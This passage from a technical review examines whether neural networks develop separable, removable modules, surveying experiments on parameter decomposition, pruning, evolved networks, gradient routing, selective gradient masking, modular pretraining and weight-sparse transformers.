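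The gap was larger when the adversary shrank the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to find a damaging combination, 3.8 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320. Some combinations of these subcomponents therefore affect the predictions strongly.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect a better decomposition to be more robust, but they doubt that complete robustness is the right goal. Even unused parts of a network have small random effects, and an adversary can select those parts whose effects add up instead of cancelling. Whether a module must withstand every possible change, or only the changes someone is likely to make, is unresolved and matters for the argument from dense updates.

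### What the components do

Most of the subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text, such as opening brackets or forms of the verb "to be". Methods that treat attention heads as units miss many of them. For example, one pair of subcomponents in the model's second layer makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens. Removing this pair's contribution eliminated that attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. Someone looking for a single responsible head would have found the behaviour spread over much of the layer.

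Although the network needs only 2.1% of the subcomponents for each token, not every subcomponent is specialised for a single behaviour. The two in this pair are important on more than 96% of tokens, and another responds both to words about women and to various scientific contexts.

One example suggests that many published circuits are too small. Given "The princess lost", the model assigned "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents active, the probability rose to 0.895. Four of them carry the information that the princess is female, and the other two respond to "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely. But when an adversary could restore parts of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

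Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six are sufficient to produce the answer but leave out most of the computation behind it, including whatever suppresses other answers. They expect the same problem wherever researchers select parts of a network without adversarial testing, which would include the weight masks and string-editing circuits described earlier. The criticism applies less to the double-addition experiment, which also showed the effect of removing each set of weights.

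To test whether the components help with editing, they chose a subcomponent that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed what it adds to the model's activity so that the model would complete every emoticon with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. LoRA fine-tuning on 10 examples affected the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but had more side effects elsewhere. The researchers had deliberately chosen a behaviour with a few dedicated subcomponents, so other behaviours may be harder to edit this way.

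In a follow-up experiment, a Goodfire researcher fine-tuned the same model by rescaling its existing subcomponents, aiming to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its English. The researcher first trained one multiplier for each of 16 subcomponents related to German, but this often damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well. Most of the 16 turned out to respond to foreign languages in general.

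The researcher then trained a single multiplier, for the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. About four tokens of German text were enough to reduce the model's German predictions to chance, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. Rank-1 LoRA needed 32 tokens. The multiplier also left French and Spanish almost intact, though the training had protected only English. It did damage Italian, to which the subcomponent also seems to respond.

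Changing one number removed one language and spared two similar ones, which is a striking case of modularity in function. The comparison with LoRA is less fair than it looks, because the decomposition had already used a large amount of German text. The best multiplier was negative, so the edit reversed the subcomponent's effect instead of deleting it. The result shows that the subcomponent can disrupt German selectively, but not that the model's knowledge of German is stored there.

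### Skills spread across neurons

The strongest evidence of tangled structure comes from attempts to reduce a general network to a single skill. If different skills used different neurons, one could delete the neurons that the chosen skill doesn't need. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this on networks trained on an artificial task. Each input contained six switches and a string of 18 bits. Each switch selected three of the bits, and the network had to report whether the selected bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Each training example had either one switch on, all of the first three, or all of the last three.

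Unlike biology and the knowledge needed for biological weapons, the two groups of skills didn't have to overlap, because they had no bits in common. Michaud and colleagues pruned the neurons that mattered least when the first three switches were on, then briefly retrained the network on that skill. They removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the skill. Even then, they could often recover some of the network's ability with the last three switches. Pruning reliably removed this second skill only after additional training with a penalty on whole neurons' weights, a kind of method covered in the next section.

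This supports the likelihood version of the argument, at least for neurons, because ordinary training often mixed skills that didn't need to be mixed. But the amount of mixing depended strongly on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. In some networks, the same pruning removed the second skill without any special training. All these networks had dense updates and the same kind of data, so the density of the updates can't explain why the skills were separable in some networks but not in others.

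Michaud and colleagues also pruned the language model Llama 3.2 1B while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. They removed either the neurons estimated to be least relevant to Python or neurons chosen at random. After a moderate amount of retraining, the two pruned versions performed the same. The model therefore does not seem to have a separate set of "Python neurons", or at least not one that this estimate can identify.

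The estimate is fairly crude. It uses the gradient to predict the effect of removing a neuron, and its predictions correlated only moderately with the actual effect. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might do better. They also did not test the model's other abilities, so the experiment does not show whether either method removed them selectively. Python is also a broad target, since predicting Python code draws on English, arithmetic and general knowledge of how documents continue.

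More fundamentally, the experiment tests only whether skills are local to neurons, not whether they are separable in some other basis. Parameter decomposition could show whether a model like Llama has separate components for Python, but Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model less than a tenth of Llama's size.

Michaud and colleagues also suggest that a model's general ability may come from a single unified algorithm instead of many specialised circuits. If so, no change of basis would separate a strong programmer from the rest of the model. Sparser updates would not solve this, because the obstacle would be the nature of the ability.

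## Training that confines its changes, and whether modules follow

All the networks in these searches had dense updates, so testing whether density caused the mixing in some of them requires a different kind of training. If dense updates cause mixing, networks trained by changing only a few connections at a time should be more modular, and so should networks in which each kind of data can change only certain weights.

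### Evolution by small changes

Simulated evolution trains networks with sparse updates. It scores a population of random networks on a task, copies the best ones with a few random changes (mutations), and repeats this for thousands of generations. Most connections pass unchanged from parent to offspring.

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved logic circuits and small neural networks in this way. The neural networks took a picture of eight black or white pixels as input. A typical goal was to report whether both the left and right halves contained an object, a task that divides neatly into two subproblems. According to *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post about this work, a fixed goal still produced highly non-modular circuits. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007)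 adds that even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that raise its score and reduce its modularity.

Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal every 20 generations, for example from "an object on both sides" to "an object on either side". These modularly varying goals keep the same subproblems but combine them differently. The networks now evolved a module for each subproblem and adapted to each new goal by rewiring the connections between modules. They also reached a given level of performance faster than under a fixed goal. The goals must share subproblems, because when they change completely at random, what evolved for one goal doesn't help with the next.

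The usual measure of modularity in this research is Q, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. In its simplest form,

Q = Σ [e/E − (d/2E)²],

where the sum runs over the modules, E is the number of connections in the network, e is the number inside a module, and d is the number of connection ends at that module's nodes. Take two triangles joined by a single connection. There are seven connections, and each triangle has three inside it and seven connection ends, so it contributes 3/7 − 1/4, or 0.18. Q is therefore 0.36. Treating all six nodes as one module would give 0. Like the clustering scores described earlier, Q measures wiring and not function.

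Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules without changing the goal. They reasoned that connections, like those in a brain, take resources to build and maintain, and that selection for using fewer resources on wiring might produce modules as a by-product. Their networks had up to 129 connection weights and thresholds, and mutation changed about three of them per generation. Selection favoured only correct answers in one group of networks, and sometimes also favoured shorter connections in the other.

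| After 25,000 generations | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

In a follow-up with networks that had already solved the task, those with a penalty on connections needed a median of 3 generations to adapt when the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", compared with 65 for those without it.

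Both groups had equally sparse mutations, so sparse updates were not enough to produce modules. Clune and colleagues also tried making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them, but this neither reduced the number of connections nor produced modules. Replacing the connection cost with a random number didn't help either, so the benefit of the connection cost did not come merely from having a second objective. A search for high-scoring networks found ones with perfect scores at many levels of modularity, which explains why selection for performance alone did not favour modules.

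Part of the rise in Q probably reflects sparse wiring rather than separate functions, because penalizing connections also raised Q on a task that required combining all the inputs. The separation of left and right inputs is better evidence of modules that match the subproblems.

Whether modules form can still depend on the kind of small change. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that when goals are modular, mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number lead to modular structure, while mutations that add a random number don't. Multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 1.5 gives 0.015, while adding 0.5 gives 0.51, so weak connections tend to stay weak under multiplication. Gradient descent doesn't exactly fit either rule. It adds its corrections, but in a network with several layers, the correction to one layer depends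 on the weights in the others.

Changing goals are not always necessary or sufficient for modularity to evolve. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, found that modules can arise when a gene network must gain a new pattern of activity while preserving an old one. But *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulations in which the target pattern alternated and modularity did not increase at any setting, even when the alternation involved only half of the pattern's genes.

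### Gradient routing

Mutations are sparse, but they can land anywhere in the network. Gradient routing controls where the changes go. It keeps the network's ordinary computation and loss, and multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the training data. For an activation a and a mask value m, the software computes

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The result is always a, so the network's output doesn't change, but the gradient through a is multiplied by m. A value of 1 gives ordinary training and 0 blocks learning through that activation.

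In the earlier single-layer example, the rows of the gradient were (1, 0, −0.5) and (−0.6, 0, 0.3). Masking the first output sets the first row to zeros and leaves the second unchanged. It also stops the error from travelling back to earlier layers through the first output.

*Gradient Routing* tested whether this could make a skill removable. The researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. The aim was a model that did badly on those stories and well on the rest. The method had three steps:

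1. **Expand:** add 64 neurons to each of the first five MLP layers.
2. **Route:** on words typical of the forest stories, weaken or reverse learning in those layers' original neurons, so that the added neurons do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate:** delete the added neurons, then briefly fine-tune the model on 64 of the other stories to repair any general damage.

As a control, they repeated the process without routing. Deleting the added neurons then had a negligible effect, so adding neurons was not enough to create a module. The reversed learning complicates this result, though, because it trains the original neurons against words such as "tree" instead of only keeping the learning out of them.

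Data filtering, which trains a new model without the forest stories, was the most robust method when all of those stories were labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed the skill more effectively than filtering did. However, routing worsened performance on the other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

A test on a model with 700 million parameters showed a larger drawback. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. The region was therefore not a module at that point, since removing it also damaged performance on unrelated text. The damage became selective only after 32 steps of repair on web text. Even after some retraining on two biology examples to try to recover the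 skill, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

### When confinement is not enough

An experiment on handwritten digits in *Gradient Routing* separates the effect of routing from that of other pressures. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, reduced each image to 32 numbers. Routing let the digits 0 to 4 train only the top 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. Training also penalized large values and correlations between the two halves. A separate decoder was then trained to reconstruct all the digits from the bottom half alone. If the split had worked, this decoder would succeed only on 5 to 9.

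| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither routing nor penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing only, with a separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Only routing and penalties together produced the intended split. Confinement alone can fail because both groups of digits are made of the same strokes, so a network that learns to encode one group can also encode the other. In another control, an autoencoder trained without penalties on only the digits 5 to 9 encoded 0 to 4 just as well, with an error of 0.08 on both groups.

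The result may not generalize. When the researchers split an image classifier's 100 classes into two groups, brief tests suggested that routing caused most of the separation and the penalty only strengthened it. Routing also significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy.

### Unlabelled data and selective gradient masking

The advantage of routing when labels are missing is surprising, because unlabelled examples can update the whole network. *Gradient Routing* proposes an explanation called absorption, in which labelled examples first build useful features in the chosen region. These features then help with similar unlabelled examples, leaving less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

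Absorption can also extend to related subjects. In one model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension came to include "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los". The effect seems to depend on the region helping to process unlabelled data. It did not occur with a rival method that used one block of neurons for labelled forest stories and another for everything else.

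Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unlabelled data escapes the region. Their method, selective gradient masking, dedicates one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer to the subject they want to remove. It computes the gradients normally and only then sets some of them to zero, so errors can still travel back through the whole network. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove, the rules were:

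| Text | Parameters that take part | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | All | The dedicated ones and the token embeddings |
| Labelled English | All but the dedicated ones | All but the dedicated ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Leakage is the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to predict Spanish as well as the masked model does after its dedicated parameters are deleted, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text the masked model saw. In one run, the masked model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. For a model with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition,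 because the model learns normally from any Spanish text that the filter misses.

This is strong evidence that dense updates don't imply a lack of modular structure. Training on unlabelled Spanish text could change every parameter, yet very little usable Spanish remained once the dedicated part was deleted. The measure covers only what the rest of the network can do alone, so it could miss knowledge of Spanish that depends on the deleted part.

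Shilov and colleagues also examined the gradients of a trained model with all masking switched off. Spanish text produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the dedicated parameters than in the non-dedicated ones, where English and Spanish produced gradients of similar size. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients probably matters as well as their size, as it did in the two-weight model.

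They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects contain some biology. The masked model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover an ordinary model's performance on biology. A model trained without articles on biology and related subjects also needed 350, and one that had unlearned biology after training needed only 50. However, the removal also lowered performance on other subjects. An ordinary model could match the masked model on general subjects with 5% less training compute, and on medicine, chemistry and environmental science with 38% less.

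Strict confinement also made biology harder to learn. Before deletion, the masked model performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Letting biology text update some shared parameters reduced this gap to 30%, but made removal slightly less complete. Biology was easy to remove from the strictest version partly because the model had learned little of it.

### Varying the amount of confinement

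In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) varied this trade-off directly. They added a small module to each MLP layer for every restricted subject, alongside a large core that is always active. Text on a subject always updates that subject's modules, and updates the shared weights with a probability that the developer chooses. Switching off a subject's modules produces a version of the model without that subject.

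They trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories and treated four story topics as restricted. Each score below is the fraction of a full training run that an ordinary model would need to perform equally well, so 1 means equal to the fully trained ordinary model. The final column gives performance after a small amount of fine-tuning meant to recover the topic.

| Restricted stories that update the shared weights | Other stories | Topic with its module | Topic without its module | Without its module, after fine-tuning |
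|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The architecture, stories and loss were the same throughout. Letting every story update the shared weights improved the model but spread the restricted topics so widely that fine-tuning almost completely restored them. This supports the likelihood version of the argument, because unrestricted updates made separation worse.

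Confinement left the scores above zero because the topics had much in common with other children's stories. In a separate comparison, models that had never seen the restricted stories scored 0.78 on them and 0.87 after fine-tuning. The remaining ability therefore does not show that the routing failed.

Roland and colleagues also tested larger models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching off modules gave results close to those of data filtering, though the team trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. When half the text was unlabelled, a 400-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. All the modules could operate together without hurting performance, although the model had never trained on labelled data with all of them active. LoRA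 adapters trained separately on a frozen core generally performed worse when combined.

Replacing the small MLP modules with LoRA adapters, while keeping the training procedure the same, gave similar results. The models' abilities with and without the added modules depended mainly on which data had trained which parameters, and little on the modules' architecture.

### Sparse weights with dense gradients

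Another approach limits the number of connections in the finished network without changing the gradients. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero. After each ordinary optimiser update, the training procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero.

On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting a circuit's components severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. That is better evidence than sufficiency alone, but it doesn't show that deleting a circuit leaves other tasks unharmed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that one can also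 explain many of the remaining weights individually, far more often than in dense models, though a weight with a clear role could still serve several behaviours.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of sparse weights from the effect of sparse updates, because the procedure also makes the net updates sparse. When it resets a weight to zero after every step, that weight has no net change, even though its gradient was not zero.

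Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) come closer to separating the two in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained small networks, with three hidden layers of 300 units, to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of binary numbers. They trained some of the networks with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the weights' absolute values to the loss. This penalty pushes every non-zero weight towards zero at each step, so it does not make the gradient steps sparse, but it leaves many weights at or near zero by the end of training.

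To find each calculation's weights, they removed one weight at a time and measured the effect on each output. They also scored how far a weight's influence was concentrated on a single calculation. The median scores after 5,000 passes through the data were:

| Strength of L1 penalty | Second weight matrix | Third weight matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 5 | intermediate | 0.88 |

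The first matrix remained largely shared, as one might expect when the calculations use the same inputs. Keeping only the weights important to one calculation mostly preserved that calculation and weakened the others. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without driving many of them to zero, produced larger and less specialised sets of important weights. So the benefit came from concentrating the computation in fewer weights, not just from making weights smaller.

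Separate outputs for the five calculations probably helped the later layers specialise, and a language model's outputs aren't divided this way. The selection rule also kept at most about a quarter of the weights in each matrix. That could put networks without a penalty at a disadvantage, because many small weights can matter together even if none matters much alone.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian extracted the networks' weights for addition and multiplication and chained them to calculate a(a + b), with no further training. This worked at every strength of the sparsity penalty, including zero, so the networks had some functional separation even without the penalty. The penalty made the extracted parts much smaller.

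### Which experiments isolate a cause

These experiments change different things, and some change more than one:

| Comparison | Intended difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Clune and colleagues, with and without connection costs | Preference for cheap wiring | The evolved networks also have fewer connections |
| Kashtan and Alon, fixed and varying goals | Whether the objective recombines its subproblems | Networks under varying goals see more than one task |
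| Roland and colleagues, restricted and unrestricted updates | Which data can change the shared weights | Restricted steps also change fewer weights |
| Gao and colleagues, sparse and dense models | Number of non-zero weights | Net updates are sparser too |
| Shi, Ouyang and Qian, with and without an L1 penalty | Pressure towards sparse weights | Overall weight size, which the L2 comparison partly addresses |

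The comparison by Roland and colleagues is the most relevant to the argument from dense updates, but the training it tests both changes fewer weights and always directs a subject's changes to the same place, so it cannot separate their effects. A training step could change equally few weights, chosen at random each time, without gathering a skill into one removable part. The networks evolved with a fixed goal had sparse, scattered changes like these and did not become modular.

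None of these studies varies only the number of weights that a gradient step changes. Adewuyi and colleagues trained a random 1% of the weights in their RL runs, but they kept the same selection throughout each run and measured performance instead of modularity. A direct test would train two identical networks on the same data, one with ordinary updates and the other with updates to a new random tenth of its weights at each step. Once both had reached the same loss, searching them for modules in the same way could show whether update density affects modularity.
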